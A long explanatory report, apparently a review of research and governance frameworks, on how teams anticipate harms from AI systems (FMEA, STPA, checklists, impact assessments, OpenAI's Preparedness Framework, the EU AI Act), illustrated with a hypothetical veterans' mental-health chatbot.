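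No formula can account for harms that neither group could have found. If nobody in either group knows that the clinic uses distress scores to schedule appointments, neither list will include the resulting harms. The overlap between the lists contains no information about them, so an estimate of 50 could be far too low.

This happened at the warfarin service, where both groups used a diagram that covered only the steps under the service's direct control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The HFMEA group discussed how well patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. Neither group mentioned that a patient's paper record might differ from the electronic one. The estimate of 190 is therefore weak evidence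 about risks outside the diagram.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared FMEA results with reports of real incidents. Teams at two English hospitals had each analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents reported over three years, 13 were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. Neither team had listed missed doses, so comparing their lists with each other could not have revealed the omission.

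The formula can also greatly overestimate the total if the methods are designed to find different things. Suppose a threat model lists 20 ways to misuse the chatbot, a hazard analysis lists 15 accidents, and only one harm is on both lists. The formula gives a total of 300 harms, but the overlap is small mainly because one method is meant to find misuse and the other accidents.

The VA's team should therefore use capture-recapture only to compare groups that work separately and look for the same kinds of harm. A small overlap would be a good reason to keep looking, but a large one would not justify stopping, particularly if both groups used the same diagram. It would be more useful to bring in a third group that includes a scheduling clerk and former patients, and ask it to draw its own diagram.

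### Most evaluations test ease of use

Potts and colleagues did not measure whether either method led the service to change anything. Evaluations of responsible AI tools have a similar gap. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, including fairness-testing software, data documentation templates, and workshop guides. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, meaning how easily the intended users can use a tool. Only four of the publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes the intended change in a particular setting.

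Many of these tools are supposed to make developers reconsider how they work, yet evaluators often judged them by how well they fitted into existing work. By that standard, a consequence scanning session that never delays a release might do well because it is easy to use, even if it changes nothing. Automation can involve a similar trade-off. One publication noted that an automated tool could save users time but leave them with a poorer understanding, because they explored less for themselves.

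Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from a list of 243 that they compiled in late 2022, so four in 37 is not a reliable estimate for all tools. Only five of the 27 were workshop guides, the type closest to most of the methods for anticipating harm. Some later trials, such as Farsight's comparison with a written guide, measured more than ease of use, but they did not measure effects on a finished product.

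Berman and colleagues suggest that tests of effectiveness draw on education research, which has long compared schools or classes that adopt a new curriculum with others that do not. Schools close and pupils move between classes during such studies, just as companies reorganise and tools change during studies of software. An AI company could introduce a method in some product teams a few months before others, then compare how often each group changed a design or postponed a launch because of a possible harm.

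Such a study would also need to involve whole teams. In most of the evaluations in the review, participants used a tool alone, often on a public dataset, and several evaluations included only students or employees of a single company. A developer may find it easy to complete an analysis in these conditions but be unable to persuade a manager to act on it at work.

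## Interviews and document studies: how teams anticipate harm at work

Experiments rarely show what happens when a developer takes a list of harms to a manager, so researchers have interviewed people who build, assess or study AI systems. They have also examined the statements computer scientists write about the possible effects of their own work.

### How specialists at six companies look for harm

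Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies about FMEA and STPA between June and August 2022. They began by asking how people already looked for social and ethical risks. Eleven participants were researchers, nine advised or reviewed product teams, eight were managers and two were engineers.

The work usually starts with one person or a small group listing possible harms. They read about similar technologies, imagine best and worst cases, and work through questions written inside the company. Some use formal human rights or impact assessments. Many would like to involve affected communities, but do so only when they have time and money. Engineers also test the model, for instance by comparing its results for different groups or trying to provoke bad outputs. One engineer called such tests "bespoke for every project".

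Participants at four of the six companies described formal ethics review teams or programmes, but people still disagreed about what counted as a risk. Some defined it as harm to users or marginalised groups, others as a breach of the company's published AI principles or of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm, while engineers often think in terms of failure. In the VA's case, an engineer looking for failures could approve the distress score, because the app records it correctly.

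The people who find a risk often cannot fix it. Ethicists and social scientists tend to work outside the product team, so they have to persuade the engineers who control the model. Some fixes take months or years. Participants had no clear guidelines on which problems a team must fix and which can wait, and in practice the choice depended on the product team's priorities and resources. After launch, participants relied largely on users, journalists and outside auditors to report harms.

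Participants blamed much of this on incentives, because companies judge product teams by what they launch. An ethics analyst said, "It's work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch." Where reviews were optional, teams adopted them unevenly. Even people who wanted to do the work had little time for it. One participant described having a month to build a dataset for adversarial tests, which meant trying to think of every keyword that could make the model go wrong.

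These are mostly the reviewers' complaints about product teams. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, so the study provides little evidence of how product teams saw the same disputes. Those teams might have replied that the warnings they received were too vague to act on.

### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

The interviewer then spent about five minutes introducing each method and about ten discussing it. The example for FMEA was a car tyre, and the example for STPA was a new surgical technique. Participants liked the ordered steps. A few noticed that FMEA resembled exercises they already did.

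They also saw gaps in both methods. FMEA did not prompt them to think about how people interact with the system, and they asked whether the effects they described should be losses to the company, to users or to society. Many preferred to begin with stakeholders and losses, as STPA does. But some doubted that STPA's control and feedback loops could represent social relations accurately, and wondered how to draw them for ecological harm. Participants also questioned whether either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. The VA's team has an easier task here than its supplier, because the team knows who will use the chatbot and why.

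Rismani and colleagues add that neither FMEA nor STPA can settle whether a system should exist. Either method might make software that guesses people's gender from data about them slightly safer, but would not address the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all. Likewise, the VA's team could remove every hazard on its list and still not know whether the money would be better spent on counsellors.

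One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Others would consider STPA only if they saw concrete evidence that it worked. That was a fair demand in 2022, and the later comparison on a text-to-image system only partly met it, because researchers rather than a product team did the analysis. Liking a method after a five-minute introduction is also a poor predictor of whether someone would finish a full analysis.

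### Hazard analysis in a hurry

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. Only one described a formal process that a company tracked. The participants said that formal hazard analysis is mainly done in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance.

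One participant developed a new method and tried to introduce it at a company. The company appreciated the thinking it encouraged, but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that analysts have to start again as soon as they finish, because the product has changed. Teams kept their records in spreadsheets and updated them by hand, and the spreadsheets made it hard to trace a hazard through the system's development. At one company, managers knew about specialised software but would not pay for it.

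Some obstacles came from how colleagues treated each other rather than from the form or the software. One team usually left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", though he might have been the person who knew most about how users behave. Elsewhere, engineers withheld details from safety staff they considered not technical enough.

One participant had worked for a company that paid employees a bonus if they reported a potential failure and it later occurred. The bonus gave people a reason to write down their worries, but they got nothing if their warning led colleagues to prevent the failure. The VA could instead reward a clerk whose warning about the distress score led the clinic to change its rule.

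Martelaro and colleagues later presented results from 11 interviews and nine survey responses, and listed the same main obstacles. The sample is too small to show how common each obstacle is, though several also appear in the larger study at six companies.

### Checklists and the "annoying squeaky wheel"

Many organisations have published checklists for AI ethics, which take less time than a hazard analysis. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies to find out what would make a checklist useful (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*). They revised a draft over the course of 14 interviews and 27 workshops. The checklist covers six stages, from the first idea for a system to changes after launch. In an early item, the team considers possible harms to each stakeholder group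 and weighs them against the expected benefits.

Thirty-three of the 48 people were product managers, data scientists, or software or machine learning engineers, so this study does include the people reviewers complain about. They described much the same pressures. "I get paid to go fast," said a software engineer whose competitors released something every week. Another said the team had no process for checking fairness, and engineers occasionally spotted a problem and discussed it among themselves.

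No stage of the work called for objections, so anyone who raised one seemed to be causing trouble. A data scientist described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", and other participants feared for their careers. A designer recalled senior staff telling a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which is hard advice to follow.

Many participants hoped a checklist would make raising concerns an ordinary part of the job, but worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking, as some had done with security checklists. Aviation history supports both the hope and the worry. Airlines relied on checklists, but some pilots skipped items or ran several together and missed critical actions, with catastrophic results. Researchers who studied the crashes traced much of the problem to how airlines were organised.

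Madaio and colleagues wrote their checklist items as prompts for discussion, without numerical thresholds, to discourage box-ticking. This makes the checklist harder to game, but teams also have more difficulty knowing when they have finished an item.

### Who decides that an item is complete?

That difficulty came up when Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners at seven organisations to adapt the same checklist to their own work. Because only three had used it before, much of what the study found concerns problems that the practitioners expected to have.

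One item is a question about whom the system will give power to or take power from. A participant loved the question but predicted that colleagues would reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone has to turn it into a task. For the veterans' chatbot, the task might be to get VA leaders to promise in writing not to cut counselling posts because the app is popular. A project manager could quickly write this task down but would need the leaders to complete it.

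Participants generally expected a product or project manager to adapt the checklist. They did not know who would judge whether the team had completed an item properly, or who could stop the project if it had not. One wanted an adviser with the training and authority to do so. Another feared that putting a compliance officer in charge would turn the exercise into "busywork".

Priorities could also differ between levels of the same organisation. A participant who advised client companies said executives cared about fairness, while middle managers wanted the best performance figures and young data scientists wanted to top the rankings. An executive's support may therefore achieve little if the managers below have other targets.

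Discussing a checklist seemed useful in itself. A data science manager who already used another ethics checklist went through it with clients or colleagues at the start of a project. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the manager could refer back to what they had agreed. This is only one person's account, but of a real experience, and it suggests that a checklist can save time later as well as take time to complete.

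### Researchers who react instead of anticipating

Researchers with no product to sell also face pressure to move quickly. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American academic institutions. All 20 thought it was important to consider the unintended consequences of research, but none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

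Yet 18 had worked on research that had unintended consequences after testing or release, and 13 of them described how this changed their later decisions. One changed research topic after reading Reddit comments that raised something the researcher had not considered. Another released a demonstration that attracted more than a million adversarial inputs, and spent nights fixing it and answering critics.

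Participants gave several reasons for not trying to anticipate harm. Some believed that research with good aims was unlikely to do much harm. A team building something for veterans in distress could easily believe this. Others relied on their university's ethics committee, but these committees protect the people who take part in a study, and US rules bar them from considering the study's wider effects on society.

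Responsibility was also unclear. Several doctoral students expected their supervisors to notice problems, while some professors believed that ethics courses had prepared students to deal with them on their own. New professors felt unprepared too. Participants wanted guidelines, examples of good practice and a record of past problems, which the methods in this field are supposed to provide. A suitable method might have helped this group, although Do and colleagues also found that academia rewards rapid progress and publication.

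### What researchers write about the impact of their work

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a broader impact statement with each paper. The following year, the organisers stopped requiring the statement but encouraged authors to write one about negative effects. They also gave authors a checklist and ethics guidelines, and introduced an ethics review that could lead to a paper's rejection (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022, *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*).

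Katzman and colleagues cite Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) to argue that technical researchers concentrate on a narrow range of likely harms caused by technical errors and overlook social effects on many of the people concerned. They also cite Liu and colleagues' finding that authors may mention harms but rarely discuss remedies or put them into practice. Researchers with these habits would probably mention that the veterans' chatbot could miss a disclosure of suicidal intent, but they might leave out the other callers to the crisis line and not discuss how many more staff the line would need.

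The task that the organisers set may partly explain this. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), a paper on the NeurIPS rule, points out that authors had no established best practice to follow and little explanation of what the statements were for. Writing a good statement takes time, and authors have little reason to spend it if the statement hardly affects whether the conference accepts the paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the rule also did not explicitly require authors to consult the public or the communities at risk.

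Timing is another weakness. One researcher told Do and colleagues that the requirement makes people think about consequences when they write a paper rather than when they design the study. By the time they write, they have chosen the data, built the system and run the tests. A team that fills in its ethical matrix the week before launch has the same problem.

Statements show what authors chose to publish, which may differ from what they considered or did. Following the same work over time would reveal more. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) does this by studying the effects of ethics flags as authors resubmit their papers.

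### Is the method at fault, or the organisation?

The same four obstacles recur in companies and universities. To find the cause of each, it helps to ask whether a better method would remove the obstacle and whether the same organisation manages similar work in other areas.

| Obstacle | What a better method could change | What only the organisation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Shorter exercises, and updates that cover only what has changed | Schedules that leave no room for any review |
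| Poor incentives | Better evidence that the work prevents harm | Rewards for launches and publications alone |
| Unclear ownership | A named person for every action | Whether that person has time and authority |
| No power to stop a launch | Very little | Who makes the decision, and what they must consider |

The method is partly to blame when teams lack time for it, because repeating a full hazard analysis after every update would be impractical for a team that releases updates weekly. But a single analysis takes 10 to 12 hours, which is a small part of a project that lasts months, and a company that does not make time for it is choosing to prioritize other work.

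Researchers are partly to blame for poor incentives. A product manager told Madaio and colleagues that fairness work did not affect the company's main performance measures and that its benefit to users was hard to prove. Few evaluations measure whether these methods change a product, so managers have some reason to be sceptical.

Naming an owner for an action helps only if the owner has the power to carry it out. FMEA already requires a named owner for every action, but participants in the six-company study said that the team assessing a component might have no power to act on what it found. Microsoft's specialists had no such power when they warned about images that imitated the work of living artists.

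The best evidence that organisations can remove these obstacles comes from accessibility, the practice of making products usable by people with disabilities. A product manager in the 2020 checklist study recalled that teams had once released products despite accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping", which shows that a fast-moving company can learn to delay a launch. A checklist had made it clear what to look for, whoever asked for the review. The comparison makes checklists look slightly more useful for AI than they are, because a tester can establish whether a screen reader can read a button, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether a veteran is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

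Before choosing between FMEA and STPA, the VA's team should therefore settle who can stop the pilot. If only the department's leaders can, the team should know which of them will read its findings and when.

### Who agrees to an interview

People who volunteer to discuss ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Several of these studies recruited participants through the researchers' contacts and then through those participants' referrals. Practice at an average company may well be worse than what participants described. Participants may also blame their employer's incentives more readily than their own lack of skill, which would make organisational obstacles look more important than they are.

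Hazards are especially awkward to discuss in interviews because knowing about a risk can create legal liability. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people to get their first eight interviews, and two participants asked for the questions in advance so they could get approval to speak. Some participants in the six-company study could not discuss confidential work. People may be least free to describe the worst cases.

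Interviews are also limited by memory. Someone who says that a team "usually" considers indirect stakeholders may be thinking of the one project where it did. Madaio and colleagues recommend that researchers watch teams work as well as interview them. An observer could count the concerns people raised at a meeting and check three months later what had happened to each, which researchers can't do reliably through interviews.

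Most of these interviews also took place before companies began building widely on general-purpose chatbots. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) still assumes that practitioners seldom try to anticipate hazards, and proposes using language models to help them. The newer products may make it even less clear who is responsible for anticipating harms. Madaio and colleagues warn that general-purpose models leave more of this work to the teams that adapt them, who may not know what data the developer used.

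### Reviews done for show

A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations carry out hazard analyses mainly to placate newer staff. A data scientist in the 2020 checklist study said that companies reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing. Critics call it ethics-washing when a company points to its review as proof of good conduct but changes nothing.

Katzman and colleagues reply that even a superficial review leaves auditors something to examine, but this is true only if staff write down something specific. An auditor can learn almost nothing from "We considered the risk of missed disclosures." But the auditor can compare a claim such as "A nurse reads every doubtful chat within an hour, including at weekends" with the nurses' rota, even if the team wrote it only to satisfy a manager.

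The prospect of an audit may also discourage people from writing anything useful. Martelaro and colleagues heard that some organisations avoid looking for hazards so that nobody can hold them responsible for what they knew. A programme manager in the six-company study, worried about making judgements without guidance, asked, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Staff will list fewer hazards if lawyers treat each one as evidence against the company.

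Katzman and colleagues propose making developers liable for skipping the exercise, which would instead give companies a reason to keep a thorough record they could use in their defence. They also want legal protection for employees who disclose risks, and a role for unions and community organisations in challenging companies' claims. These groups could, for example, ask the VA for the weekend rota before the pilot begins, while there is still time to hire a nurse.

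## Published review processes: how the methods are combined before launch

To judge the VA team's work, an auditor needs a procedure to compare it with. Universities, companies and public bodies have published several. These procedures set out what a team should do at each stage and sometimes who must approve the result, but an organisation's staff might not follow them.

### The Markkula workflow

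*Ethics in Tech Practice* (Vallor, Green and Raicu, 2018) assigns the exercises in the Markkula Center's toolkit to nine stages of product development. The last column of the table gives a question the VA's team might ask at each stage.

| Stage | Exercises | Possible question for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Study similar products and their outcomes | What went wrong when a charity replaced its helpline with a chatbot? |
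| Sketch | Expand the ethical circle | Whom would the app affect besides veterans? |
| Feasibility | Ethical risk scan, pre-mortem | Would anyone read the chats at weekends? |
| Prototype | Expand the circle, check the benefits | Does it work for veterans who mix English and Spanish? |
| Interface design | Expand the circle, think about "the terrible people" | What can a partner see on the phone? |
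| Development | Think about the terrible people, check the benefits | Is this still support for people who are waiting, or has it become a way to rank them? |
| Testing | Expand the circle, pre-mortem | Are all our testers enthusiasts? |
| Release | Think about the terrible people, set up feedback channels | How does a counsellor report a problem? |
| Feedback | Expand the circle, act on the feedback | Who hears from other callers to the crisis line? |

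The team does the stakeholder exercise at five of the nine stages because it learns something new each time. When the app is only a sketch, the team can only imagine who might have trouble with it, but once there is a prototype, the team can watch those people use it. The team also uses the results of each exercise in the next. It uses the stakeholder list to decide whose interests the risk scan should cover, and the pre-mortem to find weaknesses to fix in the prototype.

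The bad-actor exercise comes rather late. The sketch stage includes a brief question about harmful uses, but the team does not think seriously about "the terrible people" until it designs the interface. By then, the VA's team may already have built a prototype that stores months of conversation. The team would do better to consider Carl, the controlling partner, during the feasibility stage. Vallor and colleagues call the workflow a quick sketch that teams must adapt. They do not say who approves the move from one stage to the next, or what finding would end the project.

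### P-FAGE: decisions to make before looking for harms

Katzman and colleagues call their four-stage process P-FAGE, for planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. They set planning apart from the rest because it determines what the other stages can achieve. It consists of five decisions, which they work through for the veterans' chatbot:

1. Who takes part? Transgender veterans and social scientists may notice that the chatbot excludes some users or answers them badly.
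2. What belongs to the system? If the team includes the VA's other services, it can foresee that veterans may drop out of human counselling, and can coordinate the app with staff training.
3. Which outcomes matter? If cuts to in-person care count as an outcome, the VA can commit itself in advance not to use the chatbot to save money.
4. Which methods will the team use? Katzman and colleagues suggest combining red teaming with user workshops.
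5. How will the team respond to harm? If a veteran is in danger, the VA might contact the police or offer a form of support that the veteran has chosen.

The fourth and fifth decisions are closely connected. A red team could find that the chatbot misses a disguised threat of suicide. A workshop could reveal that veterans disguise such messages because they fear the police will come to the door. More red teaming might improve detection, but veterans would still have a reason to hide the danger. Katzman and colleagues mention combining red teaming with workshops only briefly. The team could run the workshop first, give the red teamers the phrases and fears that veterans describe, and then show the red teamers' invented conversations to a second workshop.

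In the action and governance stage, the team reduces the harms it has foreseen and prepares for those it cannot prevent. For harms outside its control, it has to involve other people, such as the managers who set clinic budgets. If the remaining risk is too high, it should consider not deploying the system. Katzman and colleagues also want safeguards that survive political change, such as protection for users' data if abortion becomes illegal. The simplest way for the VA to do this could be to delete conversations early, since a later government cannot obtain records that no longer exist.

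In the evaluation stage, the team asks which methods led to real improvements and which were "performative". If a workshop led to three design changes and a checklist led to none, for example, the next round of planning should give more time to workshops.

P-FAGE comes from a review of research in future studies, safety engineering and anticipatory governance. Katzman and colleagues have not tested it against another process. They also leave open how a team should rank harms and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

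### Who can stop a launch at Microsoft?

The version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard that the company published in June 2022 requires an impact assessment for every AI system. The product team fills in a template early, usually while defining the product. For each intended use, the team lists the stakeholders and the possible benefits and harms to them. It also considers the system's limitations, failures and misuse.

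Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team reviews the assessment at least once a year, and also when it adds a use or moves the system to a new stage of release. The team would also have to report the veterans' chatbot to the company's Office of Responsible AI, because this rule covers any system that could injure someone physically or psychologically, affect their legal status or life opportunities, or threaten human rights. The office can impose further requirements.

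A missing approval can therefore stop a product before anyone builds it. But the Standard leaves the choice of reviewers to each division's compliance process, and an outsider cannot tell whether those reviewers report to the executive who wants the launch.

### OpenAI's process for its most capable models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about who decides. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. For each area, the company maintains a threat model and defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Before release, a model goes through these steps:

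1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as red teaming by experts.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It matches each route to severe harm with safeguards, gives evidence that they work and assesses the remaining risk.
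4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

The two reports show what each step provides for the next. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and can decide without it, so the group has much less power than its place in the process suggests. A model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, but the chief executive or a delegate ultimately judges whether they are sufficient.

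OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, also requires it to record why it accepts a risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The VA could do the same. For example, it might accept the risk of missed disclosures only while a nurse reads every doubtful chat within an hour. If the nurse left, the approval would lapse until the VA found a replacement.

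Neither document would protect a veteran who comes to depend on the chatbot. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. If the VA's supplier used an OpenAI model, the team could not treat OpenAI's approval as evidence that the chatbot was safe for VA patients.

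Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. Two weeks later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards for release.

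It is also unclear who now carries out the process. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, may provide better evidence of how the process works in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how their staff will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.

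### What NIST and ISO recommend

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation. It groups the work into four functions. Under Map, a team describes the system's purpose, setting and effects on people, and should learn enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks, and records those it cannot measure. Under Manage, it sets priorities, decides whether to proceed and makes sure someone can switch the system off. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities for the other three functions.

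ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives more detailed guidance on impact assessments. It covers when to do one, who is responsible, which uses need closer scrutiny, and who approves the result. It recommends recording foreseeable misuse, the people affected, and possible benefits as well as harms. Because these are recommendations rather than requirements, a company cannot be certified as complying with the standard.

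Neither document prescribes a particular method, such as STPA. The VA's team could put its ethical matrix and control structure under Map and its red teaming under Measure. This flexibility suits organisations of very different sizes, but two teams could follow the framework and do work of very different quality.

The first decision, whether to use AI at all, deserves more attention than it usually gets. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders skip it and go straight to how to use AI. For the VA, making this decision means comparing the chatbot with a weekly call from a nurse before signing a contract with a supplier.

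### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act makes some of these recommendations mandatory for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market, to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and test the system against criteria set in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act does not give a figure for how much risk is acceptable.

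Article 27 requires some deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and in what way, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong. The deployers covered include public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or insurance, according to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from the Spanish consumer federation CECU.

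Neither duty applies yet. A law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
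| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 27 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

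Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management. On 16 November, the Commission published a draft questionnaire for Article 27 and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, send the results to the authorities and update their answers when circumstances change, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

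The Act would not cover an app that only the VA uses in the United States. A similar European app could fall under the high-risk rules if a clinic used its distress scores to decide who gets care. The closest equivalent for the VA is an April 2025 White House memorandum that required federal agencies to test high-impact AI and complete an impact assessment before using it.

### Combining rights and ethics

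A rights assessment and an ethics review can reach different conclusions about the same feature. In May 2026, the Commission's research department published advice on doing both for AI projects that apply for EU research money. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, explains that an ethics assessment considers whether a system fits the values of the communities where people will use it, while a rights assessment considers whether it respects what each person is entitled to. Most veterans at a clinic might be happy for counsellors to read summaries of their chats, but a veteran who objects still has a right to privacy. A chatbot that addresses everyone by military rank may violate nobody's rights but still be unbearable to someone who left the army after an assault.

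The note has separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers. Researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people at risk and the difficulty of repairing the damage. They do not turn these ratings into numbers or average them across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Better access to care therefore cannot offset a serious loss of privacy, whereas the Risk Priority Number in FMEA allows such offsetting.

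Many organisations already assess data protection, but in practice these assessments include little about other rights. People reviewing the chatbot for data protection would probably check where the VA stores conversations, but might overlook the poorer service for veterans who mix English and Spanish.

The note is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations. Rijo also points out that its web sources date from early 2024 and that it omits the postponed deadlines. The note is useful to the VA mainly for its rating method, which does not depend on European law.

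The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing these assessments to a checklist. The AI Act's preamble suggests involving stakeholders, and *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a process for doing so.

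### One sequence for the veterans' chatbot

The VA's team could combine these ideas in nine steps.

| Step | Work | What the team hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Compare the chatbot with alternatives, and settle who takes part and who can stop the pilot | A purpose, a boundary for the system and a named decision-maker |
| 2. List the people affected | Fill in an ethical matrix with former patients, partners and crisis line staff | Losses to prevent, and people whom misuse could hurt |
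| 3. Analyse hazards and threats | Apply STPA to the app and the clinic, and write a threat model | Unsafe actions, routes for misuse, and stakeholders missing from step 2 |
| 4. Examine critical functions | Apply FMEA and list edge cases | Messages, users and settings to test |
| 5. Merge the results | Combine duplicates, rate each harm and give it an owner | One list of harms, with conditions for launch |
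| 6. Test | Run red teaming, compare groups and hold user workshops | Evidence on each condition, and any new harms |
| 7. Hold a pre-mortem | Imagine failure with the test results on the table | Last changes to the plan |
| 8. Decide | Approve, postpone or abandon the pilot, with written reasons | Limits for the first stage |
| 9. Release in stages and monitor | Expand only if each stage meets its conditions | Findings for the next round of steps 2 to 7 |

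Using the ethical matrix, the team identifies one harm, that a veteran in danger gets no help because the chatbot misses an indirect disclosure. With STPA, the team turns this harm into a requirement that someone who can help learns of every disclosure in time. The team then uses FMEA to identify a possible cause, too few test messages in military slang, and adds slang to its edge cases. The testers write messages in that slang and report the results for each group to the decision-maker.

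The team also has to go back to earlier steps when it learns something new. In step 3, for example, it discovers that a scheduling clerk uses the distress scores, so it returns to step 2 and asks the clerk and the veterans on the list what a delay would mean for them.

### Setting priorities and conditions for launch

In step 5, the team should rate harms in words, as Mantelero recommends, and put any harm that could kill someone at the top. The list might include these entries.

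| Harm | Found with | Level | Owner | Condition for launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses a disclosure of suicidal intent | Matrix, STPA, FMEA | Very high | Head of counselling | It recognises at least 90 per cent of test disclosures in every group, and a nurse rings each veteran weekly |
| Extra calls delay other callers to the crisis line | Matrix, STPA | Very high | Crisis line supervisor | The line has staff for 22 more calls a day |
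| A partner reads the chats | Threat model | High | Product manager | Veterans can choose telephone support, with no app on the phone |
| Low distress scores push an appointment back | STPA | High | Clinic manager | The clinic forbids staff to use chat data for scheduling |
| The chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | FMEA | Low | Engineer | None; the engineer can correct errors after launch |

The team should agree on these conditions before testing starts. Otherwise, if the chatbot recognises 84 per cent of disclosures in one group, people who want to launch will be tempted to decide that this is good enough. The decision-maker should not belong to the product team. They could still accept a failed condition, but would have to sign a written explanation. This will not stop an official who is determined to launch, but it makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew about the failure.

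### What a staged release can reveal

A small first stage limits how many people a mistake can hurt. It also tests things that cannot be tested in a laboratory, such as whether the nurse has time for the weekly calls. But it gives much less assurance about rare failures than managers may expect.

If a failure has not occurred in n independent conversations, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The table applies this to three stages. As before, each veteran has ten conversations in three months, the chatbot recommends the crisis line in one in 50 conversations, and half of the veterans who receive that recommendation call.

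| Stage | Veterans | Conversations | Highest plausible rate after no observed failures | Extra crisis line calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 200 | 2,000 | 1 in 670 | 0.2 |
| Ten clinics | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 2 |
| Full service | 20,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 22 |

After three months without a failure at one clinic, the chatbot could still mishandle one conversation in 670, which would mean about 300 failures in the full service. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because conversations with the same veteran are not independent. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure. A nurse could read all of the roughly 22 conversations a day at one clinic, but the full service would have more than 2,000 a day, so the team would have to rely on samples and automatic warnings.

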